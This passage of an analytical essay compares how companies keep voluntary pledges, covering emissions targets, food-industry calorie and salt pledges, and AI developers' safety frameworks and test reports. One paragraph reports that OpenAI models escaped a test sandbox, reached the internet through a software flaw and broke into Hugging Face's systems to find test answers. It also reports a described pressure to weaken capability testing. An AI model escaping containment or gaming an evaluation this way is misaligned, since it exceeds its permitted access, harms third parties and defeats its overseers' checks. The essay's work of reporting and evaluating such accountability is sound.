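| Leave them out | 633 | 721 | 88% |
| Assume 63.2% missed and the rest succeeded | 751 | 1,041 | 72% |

The 72% figure assumes that disappeared firms with intensity targets would have missed as often as those with absolute targets. If every disappeared firm had met its old target, the rate would be 92%, so the true rate is between 61% and 92%. The 88% figure counts only targets with a reported outcome and is probably much too high. Under the assumption behind the 72% figure, about 290 firms missed their targets, and 202 of them, or roughly seven in ten, never reported an outcome.

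Missed targets drew little attention, even when companies reported them. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that missed their targets, and only 26 of those acknowledged the failure. Sixteen used plain words such as "missed", while the other ten left readers to compare the target with the result. Twelve firms in the whole sample issued a press release about the outcome of their target, and all twelve had met it. The media covered the outcome for 48 of the firms that met their targets, three of those that missed them and none of those whose targets had disappeared.

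The study also looked for penalties for missing targets. Share prices did not react significantly over the three days around the release of the results. Media sentiment and environmental scores from rating agencies did not worsen significantly for firms that missed their targets compared with firms that met them. Firms that missed also did not receive significantly more shareholder proposals on the environment. However, one agency, MSCI, gave lower environmental scores to firms that missed unambitious targets.

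When companies announced targets, by contrast, their media sentiment and environmental scores improved, though share prices again did not move significantly. The media covered the announcements of 89 firms but the outcomes of only 51. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target and risk very little if it later missed it.

The media covered three of the firms that missed their targets, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three had admitted the failure in their own reports. After headlines about the failures, shares in Kraft Heinz and FedEx fell by about 6% and 4% relative to the returns expected from market movements, and both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two firms are too few to show that the articles caused any of this. But if publicity does hurt companies, it hurts those that admit failure, which gives a company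 that misses a target a reason to stop mentioning the target.

Legal pressure may have a similar side effect. Firms in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or carbon pricing had lower success rates, mostly because more of their targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these firms face more pressure to succeed, which would give them a reason to drop a target rather than miss it. They also suggest that companies elsewhere may report success less reliably.

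Nearly all of this evidence comes from what companies told CDP, although the researchers confirmed that firms reporting failure had cut their emissions less. The study measures follow-through but does not estimate the pledge effect, because it compares firms that met their targets with firms that didn't and includes no firms without targets. Some of the 633 successes may have come from firms whose emissions were falling anyway.

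### Who met the Seoul deadline

Outcomes of AI pledges can be sorted in much the same way. A company may meet a pledge on time, meet it late, or miss it. It may also drop the pledge by no longer mentioning it, or rewrite it by openly replacing it with a different one. The distinctions matter because, as with the emissions targets, a success rate can change a great deal depending on how dropped and rewritten pledges are counted.

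The French summit, the deadline for the Seoul frameworks, opened on 10 February 2025. METR counted twelve published frameworks that March. Ten came from the sixteen original signatories and two from companies that joined only in February 2025, Magic and Nvidia. The original sixteen divide as follows:

| Outcome | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | 9 |
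| Draft in February 2025, fuller version that August | xAI | 1 |
| Related document instead of a framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| Nothing published by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | 4 |

A count made in March could include a company that was a few weeks late, but the result depends more on what qualifies as a framework. xAI's February draft was largely placeholders, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists IBM and Samsung separately, because IBM only summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on the user's own device. Without these three, nine of the sixteen companies, or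 56%, met the deadline. Including xAI raises the figure to 63%, and including IBM and Samsung as well raises it to 75%.

Once the deadline passed, it seems to have stopped prompting companies to publish. METR still counted twelve frameworks in December 2025, so none of the companies without one had published in the previous nine months. The Future of Life Institute, whose evidence runs to June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (by then called Z.ai) still had no published framework. Of the four companies that joined in February 2025, MiniMax and 01.AI hadn't published one by December either, although they can hardly have been expected to have one on the day they signed.

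These companies publicly missed the deadline, so nobody needs to estimate their outcomes the way Jiang and colleagues had to for the emissions targets that disappeared.

The companies promised not only to publish a framework but also to include risk thresholds and conditions for halting. The Midas Project (2025) graded the sixteen original signatories on the pledge shortly after the deadline and judged that ten had not publicly fulfilled all of its components, including Meta, which had published on time. The highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F. Like the Future of Life Institute's grades, these reflect the standards of a group that wants stricter safeguards. METR's comparison depends less on opinion because it records only whether a framework contains a given element. In December 2025, eight of the ten frameworks from original signatories set capability thresholds.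 Only six, those of Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, also set conditions for halting both deployment and development. By this stricter reading, 6 of 16 companies, or 38%, had delivered what they promised, and several of those conditions were qualified.

The Seoul text contains no exception for what competitors do or what safety costs. Google and Meta met its deadline, but each published a framework with such an exception. Google's framework of February 2025 described the safety measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and said Google's own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did something similar. Meta's framework promised security for its most dangerous models only as far as was "commercially practicable".

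A company may also have a framework without having fully carried it out. The Future of Life Institute's Index, which draws partly on companies' own survey answers, describes the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress two years after the Seoul summit.

### Late and missing test reports

Whether a test report is late depends on when it was due, and neither the White House pledge nor the Seoul pledge gives a number of days. The best-documented dispute concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was arguably the most capable model available when it came out. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, sets out the dates:

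| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google makes the model available to anyone, free of charge, as an "experimental" release, with no information on safety tests |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini explains that there is no model card because the release is experimental |
| 9 April | Google tells Fortune that it tested the model internally before release, but doesn't answer questions about the UK's AI Security Institute |
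| 16 April | Google relabels the model a "preview" and publishes a model card that doesn't mention outside testing |
| 28 April | Google adds a reference to outside testers without naming them |

The model card came 22 days after the release, as TIME reported, and contained only a short section on safety tests. A longer report followed in late June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter organised by PauseAI that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). However, Google had not given the institute access before the model's release.

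Whether Google broke its pledge depends on what "deploying" means. If a company deploys a model when the public can first use it, the report was three weeks late. If an experimental release doesn't count, the report appeared on the day of deployment. The first definition is much more sensible, because calling a release experimental doesn't make the model less dangerous. The parliamentarians asked Google to adopt that definition and to commit to a timetable for its reports.

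In the Seoul text, however, companies promised to assess risks before deployment, which Google says it did, and not to publish a report on the day of release. PauseAI accuses Google only of violating the "spirit" of that commitment. It has a stronger case under another clause, which requires companies to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders are involved in assessing risk. Google did not say until August, five months after the release, whether the British institute had been involved. That promise is best classed as met late and only in part, since Google has not named the other testers.

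Other disputes were about whether the company owed a report at all. OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025. It said the model was "not a frontier model" because some of its other models beat it on many benchmarks. The Seoul commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so OpenAI had a reasonable case under that pledge. Google told Fortune that it would release a fuller safety report "once per model family", which could leave specialised versions without published results of their own. These rules affect the success rate in the same way as leaving out the emissions targets that disappeared, because a release that is out of scope can't count as a failure.

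Developers can also dispute whether a change to a model is large enough to require new tests. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for a new evaluation after a material increase in performance. Gallagher reports that a Google spokesperson first said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model, which would mean that people used that model for seven days before Google published any results for it. This is plausible, but Google has not confirmed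 it.

xAI offers a rare case in which a framework contained a number. Its August 2025 version barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company's explanation, Gallagher writes, was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. If the framework contained no such exception, this was a plain breach. A vaguer promise would have been much harder to catch xAI breaking, which gives other developers a reason to avoid numbers.

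Journalists and campaigners found these cases by looking for failures, so the cases show that reports are sometimes late or missing, but not how often. To measure that, a researcher would need a list of every release by every signatory, with the dates of public access and of the first safety report. The researcher would also need a rule, not chosen by the companies, for deciding which releases the pledge covers.

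### The allegation against OpenAI under California law

Since January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and has forbidden misleading statements about compliance. Because developers still write their own frameworks, a promise that was once voluntary can become enforceable as the company wrote it, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

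The first public allegation came within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February. It was the first model the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that it chose this classification without definitive evidence that the model reached that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that the High classification also required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work. The group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

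OpenAI denied any violation and said it was "confident in our compliance". It argued that the extra safeguards apply only when a model has both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. Its tests had not found such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed out that it had clarified the meaning in the new model's safety report.

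Critics objected to both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the original wording was clear, as did Steven Adler and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, AI safety commentators whom Gallagher cites. The Midas Project added that an ambiguous rule should be clarified before a release. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

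The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so in February there was only an allegation and a denial. OpenAI's case is weakest on timing, because the company explained what the rule meant in the same document that announced a model that might have broken it. Even if the drafters always intended that meaning, an outsider can't distinguish the explanation from an exception the company invented for that model.

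In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Several experts told Fortune that this seemed to meet the framework's "Critical" level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*). At that level, OpenAI had pledged to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were Critical, but it promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

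Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, believed that the models had crossed the Critical threshold but saw how OpenAI could dispute it. The definition of Critical refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the ones used against Hugging Face were severe enough. But according to reports Nolan cites, the models had worked independently for days, so it would be hard for OpenAI to repeat its February argument about a lack of long-range autonomy.

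An emissions target falls due on a public date, but a promise to halt development falls due when a model reaches a certain level of capability, and the developer decides when that has happened. Even the highly public Hugging Face break-in did not settle whether OpenAI's promise had come due.

### Promises rewritten before they came due

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy tied safeguards to capability levels and committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures couldn't keep up. Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July, for a total of nine in under three years.

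Anthropic's new policy separates what the company thinks the whole industry should do from what it will do alone. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with provisions for outside review. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of version 3.2, the company may justify going ahead partly by comparing its models and safeguards with those of competitors. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the company has in effect given up hard limits on releasing models and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable.

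Firstpost reported that Anthropic attributed the change to stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense with competitors "blazing ahead". Anthropic had warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The pause was therefore conditional, although many people took it to be firm.

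Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gives another reason, which Gallagher quotes. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding those capabilities could have forced a very costly slowdown. He does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But if he is right about the pressure, a promise to pause can undermine a promise to test, because the developer runs the test itself and can easily avoid a result that would require a pause by using weak elicitation. Removing the promise to pause could then lead developers to test more honestly. It would also mean that finding a dangerous capability triggered less action, so the public might learn more about a dangerous model but have less assurance that anyone would hold it back.

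Other developers have loosened their promises too. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded in July 2026 that four companies had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause:

| Company | Framework the reviewers saw | What had changed, according to the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2, April 2026 | A commitment to pause alone became a promise to consider pausing, depending on competitors |
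| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | The company may adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | The pause commitments in earlier versions no longer have effect |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | The company retreated from its pause commitments |

OpenAI may relax its safeguards in this way only if doing so doesn't raise the overall risk of severe harm, it acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than those of the other developers. Google reasoned in the 2025 framework that some safeguards do society much less good if only one developer adopts them. Neither the Index nor Axios' article on its findings, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, gives a reason from Meta.

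The argument from competition has some force, because if one developer stops and several others carry on, one of them will develop the dangerous capability anyway, perhaps with less care. But competitors already existed when the companies made these promises, and a pledge to pause only if everyone else does is much weaker than the one they announced. Gallagher notes that the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that developers would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

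### The text a developer signed and the text in force

Rewriting a policy makes it harder to measure whether a company keeps its pledges, because the company can always obey its current policy while making that policy weaker. Suppose that in March 2026 Anthropic had found a model to be above one of its danger thresholds, lacked the matching safeguards, and released it anyway with a published argument that competitors' models were no safer. This would have been a serious breach of the policy in force that January, but it could have fully complied with the version 3 approach. In a milder case, METR's comparison in December 2025 listed Anthropic as having conditions for halting development, and two months later the company removed that commitment without having broken any promise in between.

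The wording of the Seoul pledge doesn't settle which text to use. The signatories agreed that their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided they publicly explain the changes and the reasons for them. That permission covers every numbered paragraph of the commitments, including the one about not developing or deploying a model whose risks are too high. Anthropic followed the procedure it had agreed to when it published a new policy with an explanation. SB 53 also holds developers to the current text. Johnston summarized the law as requiring developers to adopt a plan of their choice, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it".

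Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is also current but remained voluntary. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. A regulator checking Anthropic's legal compliance would therefore use a different text from a researcher checking its best-known promise.

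There are good reasons to let companies revise their pledges. The science of testing changes quickly, and a threshold set in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Some of the firms whose emissions targets disappeared had replaced them with tougher ones, and it would be unfair to say they broke their promises. But people gave companies credit for the original pledge. If evaluators look only at the current text, a company can take the credit when it signs and remove the demanding parts before they fall due. Firms with emissions targets similarly gained from announcing them and lost little when they missed them.

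The fair standard for deciding whether a developer broke a rule is the text in force when it acted. To judge how far anyone can rely on the developer's next promise, the evaluator has to compare its conduct with the text it originally announced, and count a weakened promise as rewritten, not as met. A company that loosens a rule long before any model comes near the threshold has changed its mind in public, but one that does so after seeing a test result that would have triggered the rule has in substance missed the promise. Outsiders can date the new text but usually not the test result, so they may be unable to tell which happened.

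METR's *Published company policies* links to the versions of Anthropic's policy back to 2023, so anyone can compare their wording clause by clause. Finding out whether a company would have kept a promise it has since withdrawn is much harder. Jiang and colleagues could estimate this for emissions targets because firms that dropped them kept reporting their emissions. A similar estimate for an AI developer would require it to keep publishing test results against its old thresholds, which neither the Seoul pledge nor SB 53 requires.

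## Comparing results with the trend already under way

Counting the companies that met their emissions targets doesn't show which of them would have done so without a pledge. A researcher who has figures from before the pledge can estimate what would have happened without it by extending the earlier trend past the pledge date. The researcher then checks whether the actual results were better or worse than that estimate.

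### The calorie pledge

In May 2010, Michelle Obama announced that 16 food and drink companies, including Coca-Cola, Kellogg, Kraft and PepsiCo, would cut 1 trillion calories from their annual US sales by 2012 and 1.5 trillion by 2015. She promised that an independent evaluator would follow the companies' progress, according to her remarks in the White House's *Partnering to Fight Childhood Obesity* (2010). The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, paid for the evaluation, and a University of North Carolina group led by Barry Popkin carried it out.

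The food companies' trillion-calorie pledge required only a small cut per person. Slining, Ng and Popkin (2012), in *Food Companies' Calorie-Reduction Pledges to Improve U.S. Diet*, calculated that the 2015 target came to about 14 calories per American per day, or 2.2% of the calories the companies had sold in 2007.

*The Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation Pledge* (Ng, Slining and Popkin, 2014) reported that the companies sold 6.4 trillion fewer calories in 2012 than in 2007, a fall of 10.6% and more than six times their 2012 target. The researchers measured sales using scanner records from shops across the country, matching each barcode to the calories on the product's label. The records left out Walmart and the warehouse clubs, so they filled that gap with data from households that scan their own shopping.

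The companies' calorie sales also fell much more than their competitors' did, by 78 calories per person per day, compared with 11 for other national brands and a similar amount for shops' own brands. According to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Major Food, Beverage Companies Remove 6.4 Trillion Calories from U.S. Marketplace* (2014), the 16 companies sold 36% of all packaged calories in 2007 but accounted for nearly four fifths of the fall. On their own, these figures suggest that the pledge worked.

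In the group's second study, *The Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation Pledge: Calories Purchased by U.S. Households with Children*, Ng and Popkin (2014) used the household scanning data to estimate the trend in purchases from 2000 to 2007, then compared it with purchases from 2008 to 2012. A recession began in December 2007. People who lose income buy different food, and a company's calorie sales can fall simply because its customers switch to cheaper brands. To allow for this, Ng and Popkin controlled for food prices, household income, employment and demographic make-up.

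With those controls, families with children bought 101 fewer packaged calories per person per day in 2012 than in 2007, according to the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Study shows food and beverage companies exceed caloric cut pledge* (2014). The pledging companies' products accounted for 66 calories of that drop, other brands for 23 and store brands for 12. But purchases of the pledging companies' products were already falling before 2008, and if that trend had continued, they would have fallen by 42 calories more than they did. Purchases of other brands and store brands fell by more than their earlier trends predicted.

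| Question | Comparison | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the companies sell at least 1 trillion fewer calories? | 2012 with 2007, all US sales | Yes, 6.4 trillion fewer |
| Did purchases of their products fall faster than before? | 2008–2012 with the 2000–2007 trend, households with children | No. By 2012 the fall was 42 calories per person per day short of the trend |

Both answers can be right, because a company can exceed its pledge while improving more slowly than before. Suppose a man who has been losing a kilogram a month promises to lose one kilogram over the next year, and loses six. He has lost six times what he promised, but at half his earlier rate.

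The baseline made the pledge even easier to keep. The companies announced the pledge in 2010, but the evaluation measured it from 2007, so it counted changes in the three years before the pledge. The companies' press release, the Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation's *Food and Beverage Manufacturers Pledging to Reduce 1.5 Trillion Calories By 2015* (2010), gave 2008 as the comparison year. The published totals for 2007 and 2012 don't show when the fall happened. If the fall was spread evenly, sales in 2009 were already about 2.6 trillion calories below the baseline, so the companies had met their 2015 target the year before they announced it.

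The household study has a related weakness. In their systematic review, *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments*, Blanchard, Bridge and colleagues (2025) point out that the study starts the "post-pledge" period in 2008, although the industry launched its initiative in October 2009 and signed the agreement in 2010. If the recession slowed the decline in some way the controls missed, the study's estimate for the pledge period includes that slowdown. The 42 calories are therefore poor evidence that the pledge did harm, but better evidence that it didn't speed up the decline. Further evidence is Ng and Popkin's finding that total packaged calories bought by these families did not change between 2011 and 2012, the first two full years after the announcement, when new recipes and smaller portions should have been reaching the shops.

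The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation publicised the 6.4 trillion figure in January 2014, eight months before the journal published the trend comparison. The university's press release that September covered both studies but left out the 42-calorie shortfall. In a journal commentary quoted in Food Politics' *The food industry's trillion calorie reduction challenge evaluated* (2014), nutrition researcher Dariush Mozaffarian called the pledge a "sham" that "merely reflected ongoing trends". The household data support him on the trends but can't show what the companies intended, though the companies presumably knew which way their own sales were going.

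The same research group found a similar pattern at Walmart, which announced a healthier food initiative in 2011. The packaged food people bought there contained less sugar and sodium by 2013, but the Global Food Research Program's *Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation's Marketplace Pledge* reports that the improvement was no faster than expected from the trend since 2000.

### Interrupted time series

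The general method is called interrupted time series. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give the standard equation:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃TXₜ

The terms are easiest to read if time is counted from the date of the pledge:

- Yₜ is the outcome at time t, such as calories bought per person per day.
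- T is the time since the pledge, negative for earlier dates.
- Xₜ is 0 before the pledge and 1 after it.
- β₀ is the level the old trend had reached when the pledge began.
- β₁ is the slope of the old trend, or how much the outcome was already changing each year.
- β₂ is any sudden jump when the pledge began.
- β₃ is the change in slope afterwards.

The counterfactual is the old trend continued, β₀ + β₁T. The estimated pledge effect after T years is the distance from that line, β₂ + β₃T. (Lopez Bernal and colleagues count T from the start of the study instead. In that case β₂ equals the jump only if the slope stays the same, which is one reason *The performance of interrupted time series designs* recommends centring time on the intervention.)

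Lopez Bernal and colleagues illustrate the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. They had 59 months of data on hospital admissions for acute heart problems, with at least 600 admissions a month. Because the immediate heart risk from passive smoking disappears quickly, they expected a sudden drop and no change in slope, so they left out β₃. Admissions fell by 11% relative to the earlier trend. Researchers should decide what shape of change they expect before looking at the results, because trying several makes it more likely that one will fit random variation.

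Few pledges have data that good. Estimating a slope takes at least two measurements on each side of the pledge, and it takes more to tell how noisy they are, because a straight line fits any two points exactly. Other events at the same time can also change the trend, as the recession might have done with calories. A comparison group that didn't sign can help if the same events affected it.

Two further problems can make a voluntary pledge look less effective than it was. Improvements often slow once companies have made the easy changes, so a straight line drawn from the early years can overstate how much they would have improved without the pledge. And if companies begin to change before they sign, some of the pledge's effect becomes part of the earlier trend.

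### Salt in England

The trend seems to have worsened during England's Public Health Responsibility Deal, which ran from 2011 to 2017. Food companies signed pledges, including some on salt. They first committed to existing targets for 2012, then set their own.

The programme it replaced was voluntary too. From 2003 to 2010 the Food Standards Agency, an independent regulator, ran a salt campaign with official targets for 85 categories of food. The agency monitored progress itself, and ministers repeatedly threatened to legislate if companies didn't comply. *Sodium in Canadian processed foods between 2010 and 2020* says that Britain's programme also praised companies that made progress and "named and shamed" those that didn't. The salt content of sliced bread in Britain fell by 20% between 2001 and 2011, while the average sodium in comparable bread in Canada rose by 4% between 2010 and 2020.

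A study published in July 2019 used an interrupted time series analysis to compare the two British programmes. Its data came from surveys in which adults aged 19 to 64 collected all their urine for 24 hours. Nearly all the salt a person eats leaves the body in urine, so this test is far more reliable than asking people what they ate. The five surveys were from 2000/01, 2006, 2008, 2011 and 2014, and the researchers put the last two in the Responsibility Deal period. They allowed for a change in the slope of the trend but not for a sudden jump in salt intake, because they didn't expect a change of programme to alter recipes immediately.

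| | Yearly fall in salt intake before 2011 | Yearly fall from 2011 | Change in slope (β₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.20 g | 0.11 g | +0.09 g |
| Women | 0.12 g | 0.07 g | +0.05 g |

Intake kept falling, but only a little more than half as fast as before. The differences were statistically significant, and adding a second, smaller set of urine samples did not substantially change the results.

This comparison sets the Responsibility Deal against what would have happened if the stricter programme had continued. It is the only one of Harrison's three comparisons that uses a different policy, and it does not show whether the Responsibility Deal was better than having no programme at all.

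Even the slowdown is less certain than it appears from the statistics. For men, a change of 0.09 g a year adds up to 0.27 g after three years, but the 2000/01 survey alone had a margin of error of about 0.45 g in either direction for men's average intake. The significance test also assumes that the earlier decline was linear and that the trend changed in 2011.

Official averages for men and women together give a different result. Public Health England, the government's health agency at the time, reported 8.8 g a day in 2005/06, 8.5 g in 2011 and 8.0 g in 2014. Taken at face value, these figures show salt intake falling about three times as fast after 2011 as before. The next survey, for 2018/19, found 8.4 g, according to *Salt campaigner 'disappointed' as report finds no progress on reduction* (Morrison, 2020). Officials judged that intake had not changed significantly since 2014 and that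 the significant drop had come between 2005/06 and 2008/09. *Salt intake in the UK*, by the campaign group Action on Salt, concludes that intake hasn't changed since 2008/09. If that is right, progress stopped two years before the Responsibility Deal began, while the programme with official targets was still running.

Food diaries give a different result from both accounts. *Contribution of reformulation, product renewal, and changes in consumer behavior* used them to estimate that sodium intake fell by 16% between 2008/09 and 2016/17, mostly because manufacturers changed their recipes. Diaries are a weaker measure of total salt, since people forget some of what they eat and rarely record the salt they add at the table, but diaries do track the recipes that companies control.

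Salt intake fell during the 2000s, but urine surveys show little sign of lasting progress after 2011. The surveys were several years apart, so nobody can date the slowdown precisely enough to attribute it to a policy that began in 2011.

### From grams of salt to cases of disease

The study's most quoted numbers are its estimates that the slower decline in salt intake caused about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 extra cases of stomach cancer in England between 2011 and 2018. These numbers are further removed from any measurement, because they come from a computer model rather than a count of cases. The model follows a synthetic population of English adults, once with salt intake falling at the old rate and once at the new rate. It converts the difference in salt into differences in blood pressure and disease, using risk estimates from earlier research and time lags of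 several years.

The result depends heavily on how the old trend is extended. In the main projection, average intake would have kept falling in a straight line to 5.8 g a day by 2025, below the recommended adult maximum of 6 g. In an alternative projection, the decline would have gradually levelled off, with intake at 6.6 g by 2025.

| Extra cases of cardiovascular disease | Straight-line decline | Decline that levels off |
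|---|---|---|
| 2011–2018 | 9,900 | 6,100 |
| 2019–2025 (projected) | 26,000 | 14,000 |

The second version seems more realistic, because the last gram of salt is probably harder to remove than the first. The ranges are also wide. For 2011 to 2018, the middle half of the simulations ran from 6,700 to 13,000 extra cardiovascular cases and from 510 to 2,300 extra stomach cancers. For cardiovascular deaths, that middle range included zero.

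Scientists disagreed about the study when it came out. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake*, Alun Hughes of University College London called it good work but noted nobody can verify its assumption that intake would have kept falling at the old rate. Tracy Parker of the British Heart Foundation objected that the study couldn't explain why the decline had slowed. Francesco Cappuccio of the University of Warwick mentioned the low response rates but found the results unsurprising given other evidence.

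Tom Sanders of King's College London, who declared past consultancy and research links with the food industry, criticised the disease model. He thought the benefits were "extraordinarily high" for such a small change in salt. He also considered the link with stomach cancer doubtful, because infection and other causes of stomach inflammation probably matter far more. These objections don't concern the urine measurements, so a reader could accept the slowdown and still reject the estimate of 9,900 cases. Whether the Responsibility Deal caused the slowdown is a separate question, which remains open even if the disease model is right.

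Researchers can also check when each company's actions began, without estimating a trend. Blanchard and colleagues describe an analysis of progress reports from 253 Responsibility Deal signatories, covering six food pledges other than salt and trans fats. Of the actions companies reported, 37% were clearly under way before the deal and another 37% possibly were. Of the organisations that pledged to remove trans fats, 91% had already done so or started when the deal began. The deal may therefore explain little of the drop in the share of adults eating more trans fat than the recommended limit, which fell from 57% before the deal to 2.5% in surveys taken within about a year of its launch.

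### When AI developers started testing

AI developers' testing pledges suit this second approach better, because there is no yearly series to put into an equation. The White House pledge dates from 21 July 2023 and the Seoul pledge from 21 May 2024. For the four developers with the longest public record, the documents give these dates:

| Developer | Had published capability tests by | First safety framework |
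|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | December 2023 |
| Meta | 18 July 2023 | February 2025 |
| Anthropic | 26 July 2023 | September 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | March 2024 | 17 May 2024 |

The test dates are the latest possible ones, since a developer may have tested long before it published anything. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* came out in March 2023, but OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack the model in August 2022, eleven months before the White House pledge. They examined whether it could help with weapons and cyberattacks. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether it could copy itself and acquire resources, and found it ineffective at both. The testers didn't have the final version and couldn't fine-tune the model, which limited how well they could draw out its abilities, but testing for dangerous capabilities clearly began before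 the pledge.

Meta's paper on its Llama 2 models appeared three days before the pledge. It briefly reports tests of whether the models could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons.

Publication dates can make testing look like a result of a pledge when it was done earlier. Anthropic published *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* five days after the pledge, but it describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over the previous six months, so nearly all of the testing came before the pledge.

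Google DeepMind is the only one of the four whose detailed results came well after July 2023. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, from March 2024, tested Gemini models for persuasion, cyberattack skills and the ability to spread by themselves. But Google DeepMind researchers had already proposed this kind of testing in May 2023, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, with co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic. The idea therefore predates the pledge, though the pledge might have sped up the work.

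At least three of the seven original signatories were testing for dangerous capabilities before they promised to, so the pledge can't have caused them to start. It might still have kept them testing, because testing takes time and a developer racing its competitors might have dropped it without a public promise. In that case, testing would have declined without the pledge, and a record showing no change would mean the pledge had succeeded. The dates when these companies began testing can't rule this out.

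The safety frameworks came later than the first tests, so their timing is more suggestive of an effect from the pledges. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs in the ten months between the two pledges, but too much else happened in that time to attribute them to any single event. In late October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their test results with the government. Days later Britain held the first AI safety summit, for which it had asked companies to publish their safety policies. Models were also improving quickly, which gave developers a reason to worry about misuse whether or not they had signed a pledge.

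Companies also knew the pledges were coming. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI met Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House on 4 May 2023, eleven weeks before the announcement. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul pledge. It may have planned the framework long before anyone drafted the pledge, in which case the pledge had no effect on it, or it may have rushed to have something ready for the summit, in which case the effect was large. Governments also tend to write pledges around what companies are already willing to do, so companies' plans can shape the pledges. Dates alone can't distinguish between these possibilities, but interviews with the people involved might.

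The best evidence that the Seoul pledge had an effect comes from the companies that had no framework when they signed it. By March 2025, nine of the original signatories had published a framework, three of them before the pledge and six in the ten months after it. The six included Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. These three companies had also signed the White House pledge, but none of them published a framework in the ten months between the two pledges. All three published one in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline, and xAI published its draft that month too.

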